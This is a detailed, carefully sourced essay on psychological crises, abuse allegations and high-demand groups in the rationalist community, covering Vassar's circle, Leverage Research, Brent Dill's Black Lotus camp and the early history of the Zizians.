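Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied in a long comment under Taylor's post. He thought that most, and perhaps all, of the people who became psychotic had been involved with either the Zizians or the circle around Michael Vassar, who had run the Singularity Institute years earlier. Vassar's circle recruited people from around MIRI and CFAR, so an observer could wrongly attribute its effects to those organizations.

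According to Alexander, Vassar taught that normal society is corrupt and traumatic and forces people to conform, and that MIRI and CFAR had become just as bad. People were supposed to "jailbreak" themselves through tough conversations that broke down their sense of self and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelic drugs. Alexander believed that drugs and paranoia together had driven several people close to psychosis, and that Vassar's friends mostly saw this as success. He wrote that when someone became fully psychotic, the circle discouraged treatment because it distrusted psychiatrists.

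Alexander admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this and that his profession made him biased. He did not think Vassar harmed people on purpose, and he noted that many people had worked with Vassar without becoming ill. He advised people to refuse if anyone from the circle offered them drugs and an explanation of why the world is corrupt.

LessWrong's users largely sided with him. Taylor's post had more than 200 points before the comment appeared. By December the post had 61 points and the comment had 382, according to Taylor.

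According to an update to the comment, Vassar rejected the account when Alexander spoke to him. They agreed that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalist network. Vassar had influenced some of the people there, though he may not have been a central member himself. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that other people then spread. Vassar denied this and promised to explain more fully when Alexander had more time.

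A text message from October 2017 supports part of Vassar's defence. A friend of his had been through a psychotic episode earlier that year, and Vassar wrote to ask how similar it had been to Taylor's. *Occupational Infohazards* quotes him as writing, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." He evidently did not regard her breakdown as a success, but the message does not show whether his ideas helped cause it.

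Taylor answered Alexander's other points in the same essay. She had tried psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, partly because of a remark by a friend who taught at CFAR events but was not an employee. The remark began "CFAR can't legally recommend" a certain drug, "but...". She already thought people around her were acting harmfully, and she found it a relief to discuss this with Vassar. In the week before she went to hospital, she spoke to him for less than an hour. He suggested a sleep medicine that made the psychosis worse. She also says their mutual friends were in touch with him when they decided to send her to a psychiatric hospital, so he had hardly kept her from treatment.

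She guesses, though she calls this highly uncertain, that Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar did, and that the structure of the place mattered more than any individual. She had also heard of two former MIRI employees who became psychotic between 2017 and 2021 without having talked much with Vassar or LaSota. If she is right about them, Vassar's circle cannot explain every case, but her information is secondhand and she gives few details.

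Other people who had been psychotic and knew Vassar joined the discussion. One said Vassar had nothing to do with it. Another blamed her own casual drug use, which she said Vassar had scolded her for. A third said Vassar was central to his delusions, but that the two had spoken very little and many other pressures had contributed. Taylor thought it implausible that Vassar could have made a man psychotic through other people. Alexander's update suggests a more modest possibility, that an idea can do harm as it passes between people even if nobody intends it.

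### Why the two explanations are hard to separate

The people around Vassar may have been at higher risk before they met him. His friend from the 2017 message, who thought Alexander's comment unfair, recalled Vassar saying that he looked for people with high "psychoticism", a personality trait in the psychologist Hans Eysenck's theory that a person can have a lot of without being ill. If Vassar chose his friends this way, they would have breakdowns more often than others in the community even if he had no effect on anyone. Critics replied that a man who seeks out such people has more reason to be careful with them.

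Another commenter under Taylor's first post suggested how Taylor and Alexander could both be right. In this account, many rationalists felt that they were good people because they worked on AI safety or gave to effective charities, and Vassar argued persuasively that much of this work was not doing what people claimed it did. Someone with other sources of self-respect could take this as an interesting opinion, but someone whose whole identity rested on saving the world might conclude that they were evil. The breakdown would then depend on both the pressure Taylor describes and the criticism Alexander blames.

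Taylor had taken drugs and slept too little shortly before her breakdown, which makes its cause even harder to establish. She agrees that psychedelics were involved, but she and Alexander disagree about why she was in such a state when she took them. No one can test whether she would have been in that state in 2017 without MIRI or without Vassar.

### Corrections and other witnesses

Taylor edited both posts as people challenged them. The most striking correction concerns Soares, who was her boss. She had written that he told her the pieces for human-level AI were probably already available, would not explain how they fitted together because that would be dangerous, and encouraged her to work it out herself. She considered this far beyond her abilities. Soares replied that he had not meant to say the tools probably already existed, and had not expected either of them to come up with a working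 design. Taylor still thinks her interpretation was reasonable at the time. Soares also said that a complaint about someone distracting "his" employees, which Taylor had taken to be about Vassar, was about someone else.

Taylor thought Alexander had described talk of "demons" and "auras" as a psychiatric emergency. Alexander explained that he meant psychosis itself was the emergency, and that such talk might be a symptom of it.

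A reply written on behalf of her former employer accepted that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but a commenter on *Occupational Infohazards* listed more than a dozen passages where she seemed to present an inference as a fact. For example, she took the lack of public discussion of one suicide as strong evidence of a cover-up, but people generally avoid discussing suicides. She also argued that her problems at MIRI and CFAR were either normal for professional work or unusually severe there, and the commenter pointed out that they could have come from outside her job.

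Former CFAR staff disagreed about how insular the team was. One, writing under a pseudonym, said the team felt alienated from the rest of society and looked down on outsiders as "normies". Another said this matched their experience "zero percent", and that their friendships outside the community had grown while they worked there. CFAR was small, but people who joined at different times or moved in different circles may have had different experiences there.

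### What journalists added

In March 2023 Ellen Huet reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* on abuse and mental illness among rationalists, bringing Taylor's hospitalisation to a general readership. Huet had not witnessed these events and relied on the people she interviewed. She concluded that the movement "valorizes extremes", such as giving the most money for the most important reason. She thought such extremes could be attractively clear but could also provide "cover for destructive or despicable behavior".

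Some readers objected that the article presented old problems as current ones. In an EA Forum discussion preserved in *All of CatGoddess's Comments + Replies*, one person wrote that to their knowledge no MIRI researcher had had a psychotic break in about a decade. Another pointed out that the article clearly dated Taylor's psychotic break to 2017. Taylor had left MIRI a few months before it, so the first person's claim could be true of MIRI employees and still mislead.

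On 16 May 2025, after the Zizians had made the subject national news, the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that the stress of feeling responsible for saving humanity had contributed to mental health crises among several rationalists. This agrees with Taylor about the pressure but does not contradict Alexander, since such stress could also have made people more easily harmed by drugs or by Vassar's ideas.

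### What changed afterwards

Salamon has been unusually open about CFAR's faults. In a 2021 comment that Taylor quotes, she wrote that CFAR's work was far from a straightforward attempt to make people more rational. She said she had not told people things she believed to be false, but had chosen what to say in a way that was "more manipulative than I let on", and had withheld information to have more control over people. She thought others went along with it partly because it was easier and partly because the work made them all feel important.

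She said she had gone through something like an existential crisis in 2020. She had begun to worry that her attempts to get many people thinking alike, at CFAR and in recruiting for MIRI, were useless in predictable ways, and that fear and urgency had made matters worse. In 2025 she told a reporter that the belief that AI will either solve every problem or kill everyone is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics."

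CFAR was largely dormant for about five years and then held pilot workshops in November 2025 and January 2026. Salamon asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality rather than "the", so it would not look like the one official home of rationality. All the staff now work part-time. Participants pay between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income, and can request a refund two weeks after returning home. The announcement advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first, and asks everyone to leave recreational drugs at home. It also says that people who tinker with their own minds need regular contact with practical tasks that show whether their new ideas work, and lists the workshops' shortage of such tasks as a problem Salamon has not solved.

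Under the announcement, Salamon gave the only figures available on the risk of attending. About 1,800 people had been to a CFAR event of four and a half days or longer, and she knew of two who became manic or psychotic during the event or shortly afterwards, or about one in 900. Both had previously had milder episodes, and one had taken cannabis that another participant had brought. She also knew of one such episode among people who had been accepted but had not yet attended. Without knowing how many people were in that group or how long they waited, nobody can tell whether the workshops raised the risk. Her count would also miss episodes she had not heard about and breakdowns like Taylor's, which came after years in the surrounding community. Salamon nevertheless guessed that the rationalist community as a whole is unusually bad at avoiding psychotic episodes, and agreed that each one deserves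 a proper review.

MIRI's changes are harder to connect with the crises. According to Taylor, MIRI reported in 2020 that it had made limited progress on the research directions it started in 2017 and that its leaders were looking for more promising ones. Soares later admitted that he had posted "political banalities" on MIRI's blog while Taylor worked there. Taylor called his and Salamon's openness a step in the right direction.

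When CFAR announced its return, a former employee who had worked there for three years until 2019 commented that they would strongly discourage friends and family from taking part. They thought certain staff, some of whom were still involved, had not reliably put participants first and had sometimes tried to steer people towards the staff's own ends. They said that for more than 95% of participants this had not been a problem, and declined to give details. Another commenter asked for specifics, because readers could not judge such a general accusation and CFAR could not answer it.

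## Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Zoe Curzi, a former researcher at Leverage Research in Oakland, California, wrote the essay that helped prompt Taylor to write about MIRI. Curzi wrote that she had prayed for hours on most nights to get rid of "demons" she thought she had caught from colleagues. Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival in Nevada, formed in the same decade around Brent Dill, who faces allegations of sexual and other abuse. Both were high-demand groups, which ask for great commitment and considerable control over members' lives. No known evidence connects either group with a killing.

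### A plan to improve the world through psychology

Geoff Anders, a philosopher with a doctorate from Rutgers University, founded Leverage in 2011. His life plan, which he made in his teens, was to work out philosophy first and then individual psychology, use both to understand societies, and then put together teams that could change them. In *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026), Lydia Laurenson describes a diagram Anders made of this plan, which starts with "Answer all philosophical questions" and ends with "Improve the world as much as possible."

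Laurenson interviewed Anders and many of his former staff, and professional fact-checkers reviewed the article. Laurenson is a close friend of one of the main sources and takes spiritual experiences more seriously than most reporters would, which is partly why former members agreed to talk. Morris calls the article "friendly" in *Crying Through the Walls*.

Anders took his idea to Jaan Tallinn at a Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had co-founded. He argued that the world's worst problems persist mainly because people understand human behaviour poorly, and that money and technology matter less. Tallinn gave him $100,000 and Peter Thiel gave hundreds of thousands more. An anonymous critic, throwaway (2018), calculated in the post *Leverage Research* that Leverage spent $2.02 million between 2012 and 2016.

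Some people joined or funded Leverage because they were worried about AI. Nevin Freeman, its fifth employee, had found LessWrong through an article on an environmental website, spent time at MIRI as a visiting fellow, and was giving half his salary to people working on AI. After meeting Anders, he gave the money to him instead, then joined Leverage. But most of the staff soon decided against doing AI research themselves because they concluded that nobody could do it safely. They hoped to produce people capable enough to solve any problem they took on.

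Accounts differ on how ambitious Leverage was. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a 2021 LessWrong post by an anonymous writer who had befriended several members, reports that they meant to gain power and then take over the government of the United States, of the world, or both, and that they believed no other organisation had a plan that could work. A critic with the username throwaway, who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014, writes similarly in the comments on *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* that the staff planned to study psychology, turn themselves into people like Elon Musk, and take over the world. Some LessWrong users doubted that many employees believed this. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who joined Leverage in 2019 and described its history on the EA Forum that year, uses the milder phrase "a general world improvement project".

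### A part in early effective altruism

Leverage and effective altruism started at about the same time and at first helped each other. According to Hesketh-Rowe, who was chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2018, Leverage set up THINK, an early project to start local EA groups, and ran the EA Summits of 2013 and 2014. The first summit took place in the house where Leverage's staff lived. Thiel and GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky appear in the promotional video, and Peter Singer joined by video call. The Centre for Effective Altruism later took over the conferences.

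The two sides fell out over how fast the movement should grow. Leverage's staff wanted it to grow quickly and thought fears for its reputation were overblown. When they could not persuade other organisations, they went ahead anyway, and Hesketh-Rowe apologised on Leverage's behalf for not trying harder to talk first. Outsiders also found Leverage hard to understand because it published little of its research. Brennan reports that members eventually found rationalist parties tiresome because they had to justify their employer instead of making small talk. They went to fewer parties, so they lost contact with people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

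### Debugging between colleagues

According to Connection Theory, Anders's account of the mind, people have certain basic goals and act in whatever way they believe will achieve them. A person therefore keeps an unwanted habit because they believe it serves one of these goals, and changing that belief should change the habit.

To try this, a member described the habit to a colleague. They drew the beliefs and actions involved as boxes connected by arrows, and looked for the belief that kept the habit going. If that belief seemed false, they discussed it until the member stopped feeling that it was true. Anders called the technique "charting". Freeman used it on his discomfort at walking past people in the street, which he and a colleague traced to ideas about how society marks some people as creepy. When the ideas seemed to shift, he felt waves of tingling and relaxation, and afterwards he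 was less anxious in public.

In a related exercise, "belief reporting", a member firmly resolved to tell the truth and then said aloud what they "really" believed. Brennan points out that someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them, mistake this for their true feelings, and end the relationship.

Some members thought the methods could do almost anything. One researcher charted her beliefs about the disabling headaches she had suffered since she was seven, and more than eight years later she told Laurenson that they were much better. Others used charting to improve their reflexes in a computer game. Anders argued that large, obvious effects could be trusted without a controlled trial. If you took a pill and floated off the ground for five minutes, then took another from the same jar and floated again, you would believe the pills worked without waiting for a trial.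 But people never float without such a pill, whereas headaches can ease by themselves and players get better at games with practice. Leverage's researchers had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from charting.

The sessions could also be frightening. Recruits heard a standard warning that the techniques appeared to cause shaking, severe depression, paranoia and sexual arousal, among other things. James Dama, a chemical physicist who arrived in 2017, sometimes heard screams and hysterical crying through the walls of the building where he lived and worked, and colleagues assured him that this was normal.

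Every member on the payroll was supposed to have such sessions with a "trainer", whose job the anonymous LessWrong writer describes as "manager + therapist". The person who judged a member's work might therefore also know their worst memories, and could treat a complaint about the job as another belief to correct. Objecting was also risky because about half the members lived in the organisation's building, and some foreigners needed their Leverage job to keep a visa. Staff signed agreements that forbade them to publish almost anything, and one received a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog on an unrelated subject.

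Anders's romantic relationships with people who worked for him made this worse. In April 2018, one of these partners discovered that he had secretly begun another relationship with a colleague. He told Laurenson that this was "the worst thing I've done". Many members suspected that his relationships affected who received money and staff.

Still, Brennan's interviewees did not describe any one person as the villain. Members trained one another, so the same person could hold power in one session and be vulnerable in the next. A trainer might break someone down for six hours, then lie awake with panic attacks from her own debugging. Groups with a practical task, such as the one that started the cryptocurrency Reserve, stayed fairly normal.

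### How the talk of demons arose

In 2015 a funder introduced some of the staff to an energy healer, Anna-Lisa Adelberg. Tyler Alterman, who had worked in psychology laboratories, expected "complete hippie nonsense". When Adelberg waved her hands around him, he began to shake, and he saw colleagues he considered hyper-rational weeping. Two years later the same funder sent a teacher of "bodywork", touch that was supposed to change a person's mental state. By then the psychology researchers believed that introspection could not reach some parts of the mind, and they began using touch to reach them. One member would touch a colleague and report whatever beliefs or images came to mind, while another drew the chart.

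Sometimes people reported the same image. By Anders's account, he pictured a warehouse with packages moving along conveyor belts during one session, and after he described it, two colleagues exclaimed that they had found a warehouse too. This would be impressive if each of them had written a description before he spoke. People who live together, talk constantly about their inner lives and expect to find shared images can easily notice when their images match and forget the times they didn't.

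Members called such things "intention objects" if they seemed to have a purpose or will of their own. The idea that they could spread grew out of ordinary experience. According to Brennan, researchers thought people pick up one another's mental habits through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals, and used "demon" as a metaphor for such a habit. Most people have also had someone else's voice repeat in their head after a heated conversation. Dama developed a model in which a mind takes in a piece of another person and then passes it on like a virus. He thought people caught the pieces that matched their emotional weaknesses, and could become immune by working on those weaknesses.

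Over time some members, but not all, came to believe literally in demons. Freeman proposed a test for colleagues who claimed to sense information from several feet away, in which they would stand on one side of a wall and tell him whether anyone was on the other side. Instead they brought him examples of successes, and he could always think of another way they might have got the information.

Emily Crotteau, regarded as gifted at bodywork, became worried about its effects. At a meeting on 4 July 2018 she presented a list of effects that included fever, nausea and an inability to be around people, and colleagues added panic attacks and paralysis. She wanted to slow the research down. Anders rebuked her soon afterwards. She says he did so because she was making people less willing to experiment, while he says he thought she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. Money was also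 a consideration, since bodywork impressed funders. The year before, Anders had promised Thiel that within three years Leverage would find or train ten "masters", people who excelled at a discipline.

Members remember several months in late 2018 as the "Intention War". Groups accused one another of passing on harmful objects, and some fought back with rituals. Even deciding whose turn it was to get groceries meant working around people's beliefs about magic. Tee Barnett's group meditated for ten to fifteen minutes at a time to cleanse themselves, which he found helpful. But when they told him he was unknowingly infecting them and asked him to avoid a good friend, he refused and left the group. He could not have disproved the accusation, because the others claimed to sense objects that he could not.

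### The break-up, Curzi's essay and the replies

Anders disbanded most of Leverage in 2019. Hesketh-Rowe explained at the time, without mentioning demons, that it needed more central management, that its teams had developed their own cultures and plans, and that many staff had joined for the freedom to choose their research. In a later working paper on the bodywork research and its effects, Leverage acknowledged psychological and physical harm and a significant rise in social tension before the break-up.

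The break-up ended the feud by removing the shared workplace. Before then, Leverage's lack of a single creed had probably helped to contain the trouble. Sceptics such as Freeman kept working there, Barnett could defy his group, and people with outside projects had somewhere to go. None of this protected members already in the worst groups, because teams kept their research secret from one another and the healthier teams often did not know what was happening.

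In her 2021 essay, Curzi described "many months of near constant terror at being mentally invaded" and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. She also believed that at least one colleague had suffered a psychotic break. Laurenson contacted the person Curzi most likely meant. That person and their boss both denied it, and Laurenson concluded that there was little evidence of psychosis at Leverage. The person's own denial deserves weight, but the boss's is less reassuring, because a psychotic episode is easy to miss in an office where people talk of demons. One reader of the anonymous LessWrong post argued that friends often miss such episodes because they take strange remarks for metaphors. Readers of that post also discussed a Leverage member who had reportedly believed that Immanuel Kant was teaching him live across time.

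Other former members remember Leverage differently. One from Curzi's working group respects her experience but says many of her specifics are the opposite of what happened. Several accept that they used the word "séance" but think she misrepresented what they were doing. Another former employee, Cathleen, wrote in reply that anyone who explores the mind deeply is likely to find very strange things. Crotteau, who saw some of the worst of it, still calls the early years "very, very idyllic". Part of the disagreement is explained by when people were there. The visitor from 2014 confirmed much of what Curzi wrote about the grand plans and the insularity but had heard nothing of demons, and bodywork did not become a major part of the programme until 2017.

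Anders responded to Curzi with sympathy and offered to reimburse former staff for therapy. Leverage also held an inquiry, which traced many of the problems to how the organisation was set up. It suggested that about three to five of some 45 people had had extremely negative experiences. Some people with bad experiences refused to speak to the investigators, so the true number may be higher. Curzi's account and others' happy memories can both be honest, since life there varied so much between teams and years.

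Leverage Research still exists as a much smaller project that studies conventional subjects. Its *Leverage Monthly* (2025) describes work on the history of science and on magnetobiology, the study of how magnetic fields affect living things.

### Black Lotus

According to CFAR, Brent Dill first commented on LessWrong in 2012 and was sharing a house with other Berkeley rationalists two years later. He helped organise community events, including the Burning Man camp that became known as Black Lotus. Some people joined in because he gave them something to do. One man had been stuck in a dead-end job for years when Dill told him he was smart and could take charge of building the camp. The man was soon working sixteen-hour days leading a team of a dozen, and found he was good at it.

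Members drew part of their outlook from *Mage: The Ascension*, a role-playing game in which belief shapes reality and mages can change the world by force of will. They hoped it would help them see past social convention and take control of their lives. Dill supposedly understood this framework better than anyone, which gave him great power over the others.

He also taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and one another, and that men act mostly to get sex and women mostly to get resources for their children. Dill attributed every choice an outsider made to a selfish motive, and if the outsider was popular, he found or invented a way they exploited weaker people. Followers who believed him had little reason to trust anyone who might have warned them about him. When a follower objected to his behaviour, Dill consulted several others and sent the one who agreed with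 him to talk to the objector, even if most of them thought he was wrong.

Brennan does not describe any plan at Black Lotus for dealing with AI. The connection to saving the world was Dill, who persuaded some people that he was an extraordinary genius and would do fantastic things once he was no longer depressed. If that was true, curing him was worth any amount of their time, money and emotional energy, and Brennan suggests that some thought it was worth sex too. This argument resembles the expected-value case for AI safety, with one man's future achievements in place of humanity's survival.

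Brennan's interviewees reported sexual boundary violations and coercion to take drugs. One thought Dill's cynical teaching did even more harm, because it took so long to trust other people again. Another still cherishes his experiences at Black Lotus when Dill was not there.

In 2019 CFAR published an account of how it had mishandled Dill. He had attended two of its workshops, helped at three other events, and told several staff members that he wanted to take control of the organisation. Most of them saw this as an unwanted offer of help. In 2017 he assisted at a summer programme for high-school students and invited one of them, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man. Other staff intervened, though the student had already decided not to go. CFAR does not believe any student was harmed.

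In January 2018 a former partner accused Dill of abuse before a panel that CFAR had set up to handle disputes. The panel advised against banning him, and CFAR's leaders followed the advice. For privacy reasons the panel left the allegations out of its report, which CFAR later compared to "a pro-Brent press release". That September three public posts described the allegations, and many other people came forward with stories about him. In November CFAR permanently banned him from its events. It now believes that he "physically, sexually, and emotionally abused at least two of his partners".

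Dill still has supporters. One pseudonymous colleague argues in *Brent Dill* (Defender, 2026) that almost all the claims against him are false and that everyone close to the matter accepts Dill's version of events. But Defender does not set out that version, explaining that nobody who knows the full story is willing to stand behind it in public, so readers have nothing to compare with the accusations. CFAR's account is more credible because it describes CFAR's own failures and some CFAR staff had been Dill's friends, but CFAR lacked a court's power to test what people told it.

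Neither Brennan nor CFAR says when the camp ended, but the public accusations and the ban took away an important way for Dill to gain people's trust. Many people told CFAR that they had met him at its events or trusted him more after seeing him there.

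## The Zizians: how the group formed and what it believed

Some of the people outsiders call the Zizians met at CFAR's events, where many people had also met Dill. Ziz LaSota, the blogger they are named after, went to three of these events between 2014 and 2018. She had moved to California hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe. By the end of 2019 she faced criminal charges over a protest against CFAR. The first of six deaths connected with her associates occurred in 2022.

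### From Alaska to the Bay Area

LaSota comes from Fairbanks, where her father researches AI at the University of Alaska. She earned a degree in computer engineering there in 2013, interned at NASA, and started but did not finish a master's degree in Illinois. She was an avid reader of LessWrong and of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and took the name Ziz from a character in another long web story, *Worm*. She attended her first CFAR workshop in July 2014, according to Bauman and Brown (2025), who reported on the group for the local news outlet Open Vallejo.

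She moved to the Bay Area in 2016 because it was "sort of [her] destiny", in words quoted by the journalist Io Dodds in *Inside the ‘Zizians’*. There she lost one job after another, moved between temporary rooms, and faced prejudice as she transitioned. Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, got to know her around this time and remembers someone "intensely ambitious and moralistic" who wanted to do good in the world.

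LessWrong's users were friendly to Ziz at first. Her blog, *Sinceriously*, began with advice on motivation and habits. Several readers praised an essay she linked on the forum. One reader said he got more out of her posts by treating her odd terms as private metaphors, and another offered to set up automatic copying of everything she wrote. She declined, partly because readers had trouble seeing her links, and added, "Y'all go your way, I'll go mine."

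### The Rationalist Fleet

LaSota's closest ally was Gwen Danielson, another trans woman who attended CFAR workshops. Both thought high rents were holding back people who could be working on AI safety. In 2017, following ordinary effective-altruist reasoning, they decided to start a fleet of boats where rationalists could live cheaply. HotAir's *SF Chronicle Lays Out the History of the Ziz Group* (2025) quotes a blog post in which Danielson said the aim was to "improve the rate of work on AI safety".

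After a time on sailboats in Berkeley, they bought an old tugboat, the *Caleb*, in Ketchikan, Alaska, and sailed it to California. They had no berth for it, so they anchored outside the harbour with thousands of gallons of diesel on board. Coast Guard inspectors found "an imminent threat to the public health". In response, LaSota and Danielson apparently bought two more boats.

The Nation (2025) describes cramped quarters, very little money and a failed attempt to gather a much larger fleet in Richardson Bay. LaSota and Danielson began to quarrel with other rationalists, who often found them aggressive. They went to fewer MIRI and CFAR events and talked more online with people who shared their views. Their circle came to include Emma Borhanian, who had reportedly worked at Google, and Alexander Leatham, known as Somni, who had also been to CFAR events.

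Most of the people around LaSota were transgender or non-binary. WHYY's *A Vermont border agent's death was the latest violence* reports that Salamon described LaSota's followers as "extremely vulnerable and isolated". Someone who has lost a secure home and a supportive family may be glad of an offer to live even on a leaking tugboat. LaSota also wrote that trans women's minds made them especially well suited to AI safety research. The group therefore offered trans women, who met with prejudice elsewhere, company and an important job.

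### Never giving in

LaSota's blog is long and full of private vocabulary, but two readers have summarised its doctrines. The pseudonymous Apollo Mojave wrote *The Zizians* to warn people away from her. A blogger called Slimepriestess gave a more sympathetic account in 2021, which the journalist Max Read quotes at length. The two accounts describe the doctrines in much the same way. Mojave's claims about how LaSota treated particular people are less reliable, because some come from unnamed informants.

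One doctrine began with timeless decision theory and Yudkowsky's advice to ignore blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays, and loses $200 in trouble and risk by carrying out the threat if the victim refuses. The threat is worth making only if the chance of payment is above one in six. A blackmailer who makes this calculation will not threaten a victim with a firm reputation for never paying.

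LaSota and her friends applied this reasoning to conflict in general. According to Mojave, they thought it was never right to surrender. They reasoned that giving in meant choosing to be the kind of person others can coerce, and that if they always fought bitterly, trying to coerce them would do an opponent more harm than good. Retaliation could therefore be right even if it made matters worse this time, as long as the other side could have predicted it.

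The calculation changes when the other side's decision does not depend on yours. Police who need to clear a road will arrest the people blocking it, whatever their reputation, and resistance only makes the arrest more dangerous. Mojave objects that LaSota's circle ignored such differences in power, and that a weaker party who never surrenders ends up in jail or dead. Other rationalists add that most people already refuse to reward bullies, though they have never studied any theory, and that anyone who derives a radically different way of life from the mathematics has probably misread it.

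LaSota's account of a quarrel with a housemate shows how she used the idea. She said that he was abusive and was trying to drive her out, and that the police told her she could not prove anything. She wondered whether she was "deontologically obligated to stay there", meaning bound by duty whatever the consequences, so that he would not profit from aggression. She also considered destroying his car's engine. If her account is accurate, she had good reason to be angry, but the theory gave her a reason to think leaving would be wrong.

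She extended the principle to governments. In a passage quoted in the newsletter From the New World, she imagined that "vampires" had seized the state and were misusing the law to silence the truth. In that case, she said, there would be "no moral obligation not to perform self defense."

### Responsibility for the world

Heroic responsibility in Yudkowsky's novel still allows for teachers and officials who do their jobs well, but LaSota came to believe there were hardly any. On her blog, she called most people "zombies" and her enemies "vampires". She decided that vampires had taken over the institutions that were supposed to save the world, and that the task therefore fell to her and a few friends.

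She also distrusted moral rules. "Never do the right thing because it's the right thing," she wrote in a post called "My Journey to the Dark Side". She called herself a Sith, after the villains of *Star Wars*. She believed society had corrupted the rules, so she advised readers to act on whatever had first made them care about right and wrong. But a person's deepest feelings can be mistaken too, and ordinary rules, such as the one against hurting people, exist partly to guard against those mistakes.

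The demands could extend to private life. Mojave quotes a comment from a blog by someone named Jay, which accuses LaSota of trying to break up a happy marriage so that one partner would spend more time saving the world.

### Animals as people

Concern for animals is common among effective altruists, who usually treat it as one cause among several and ask how much suffering a given amount of money can prevent. LaSota's view was less open to compromise: according to Slimepriestess, she considered every creature with even the potential to be sentient a person, with the same rights as a human. On this view, eating meat was a holocaust, and most of humanity was a race of "flesh eating monsters".

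LaSota sometimes made exceptions. In a post that Mojave quotes, she recalls finding four ants in her bathtub when she wanted a shower before work. She was unsure whether ants had feelings, but she tried to imagine them as people and considered carrying them out with paper and a cup. She killed them, reasoning that smelling bad at work might harm her efforts to save the world, which would be worse than the deaths of four people cut off from everyone else. An ordinary vegan might have killed the ants without much thought, but LaSota had persuaded herself that her mission could justify killing beings she was trying to regard as people.

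Her view of animals also gave her a reason to reject MIRI's programme. LaSota feared that an AI guided by humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", as Yudkowsky had proposed, would permanently preserve the slaughter of animals, since almost everyone eats meat. But people who knew more and had thought longer might give up meat. Her circle seems to have partly agreed, because Mojave says they expected any honest person to end up a strict vegan. They concluded that researchers still trying to "figure out human values" were cowards who refused to face an answer they already had.

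LaSota wrote that she had spent a long time "suffering from Basilisks", and Mojave thinks she dealt with this fear by trying to become a basilisk herself. Mojave says LaSota wanted trials after the singularity to punish people for eating meat, but admits that LaSota did not write this publicly. A flyer from the 2019 protest is better evidence. It contains the line "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it". Like Roko's post, the line describes a benevolent power that will punish people for what they did before it won. Mojave reads it as a threat against everyone who works towards the singularity without being vegan.

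### Two people in one head

CFAR advertised help in "making better use of our internal advisors", which was a way of talking about mixed feelings. Danielson developed a theory that everyone contains several personalities, and she presented some of her techniques at CFAR's alumni retreat in 2017. In LaSota's version, each half of the brain was a separate person with its own values and gender, and the two halves "often desire to kill each other", in words WHYY quotes.

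She thought each half was either good or "nongood", and that nobody could change which it was. In her view, a nongood half could act with full energy only to survive or to protect its children. According to both summaries, about one person in 20 is "single good", with one good half, and one in 400 is "double good".

These numbers are inconsistent. If each half independently has a one-in-20 chance of being good, one person in 400 is indeed double good, but almost one in ten is single good, because either half can be the good one. If instead one person in 20 is single good, only about one in 1,500 is double good.

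More importantly, nobody could check who belonged in which class. LaSota considered herself double good. According to Salamon, LaSota and Danielson agreed that Danielson was only single good and "had to be watched carefully". Mojave says LaSota told nearly everyone she recruited that they were single good too. Anyone who believed this had a reason to distrust their own objections, which might come from their bad half. Leverage's staff had faced the same difficulty when colleagues claimed to sense harmful objects in them.

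LaSota also taught that the two halves often differed in gender. Mojave presents this as a trick for unsettling recruits, since LaSota could always surprise them with a claim about their other half. But LaSota also applied the theory to herself and named each of her halves, so she may well have believed it.

### Sleep deprivation and the death of Maia Pasek

In 2018 LaSota and some friends tried to sleep with one half of the brain at a time, as dolphins can. They hoped to make the two people they believed were in each head aware of themselves separately. They called the technique "unihemispheric sleep" and the result "debucketing". In practice it meant going without proper sleep. Many rationalists experimented on their own minds, but most of CFAR's exercises were much milder than this. Mojave suggests that the technique may create the divided feeling it is supposed to reveal, and warns that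 people can feel rested afterwards when they are not.

LaSota also talked with Michael Vassar, the former head of the Singularity Institute. Scott Alexander used the word "jailbreak" for the methods of Vassar's circle. He took the word from LaSota's account of these conversations, and said he did not know whether Vassar used it himself.

Maia Pasek, a LessWrong user who had written well-liked guides to changing one's habits of thought, took part in the sleep experiments and died by suicide in 2018. Mojave blames LaSota. Citing someone "familiar with the matter", Mojave says that LaSota led sessions in which Pasek, already exhausted, had to dwell on suicidal feelings, and that Pasek then used the technique in place of real sleep. LaSota wrote that Pasek had not done it correctly. She later defended the practice to Salamon and, according to the *San Francisco Chronicle*, pointed to the death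 as proof that it worked.

Mojave's informant is anonymous, so nobody can check what happened in those sessions. One person who studied Pasek's notes thinks Pasek was in serious trouble before meeting LaSota, driven by fear and a sense of having to save the world. That would not clear LaSota, because someone in that state would be in more danger from lost sleep and from a theory that half of their mind was an enemy.

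Another associate, Jay Winterford, died by suicide in 2021. Read points out that Winterford's last blog post alludes to some of LaSota's ideas. The post is evidence that Winterford was thinking about them, but it does little to explain the death.

### The break with CFAR and MIRI

In 2018 LaSota applied for a month-long summer fellowship run jointly by MIRI and CFAR. Salamon asked the admissions committee to reject LaSota because of her "weird" behaviour and how she dealt with other participants, but the committee overruled Salamon. Salamon later said that during the programme she was "physically afraid in a way I've never been with anyone else". Other staff also grew worried, partly because LaSota kept talking about apocalyptic events, and Salamon stopped inviting her.

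Salamon thinks wounded ambition explains much of what followed. She told the *Chronicle* that LaSota had repeatedly pressed MIRI to adopt Danielson's psychological theories, and turned against it after failing to gain influence. She imagined the group deciding, "we're going to be the main characters anyway," in a remark to *The New York Times* that the writer Ian Leslie quotes.

LaSota, who had moved across the continent to work on AI risk, described a painful rejection. According to Read, a senior person at CFAR told LaSota that she was probably "net negative" for that work. In effective altruism, this means that the world would be better off if she did not try.

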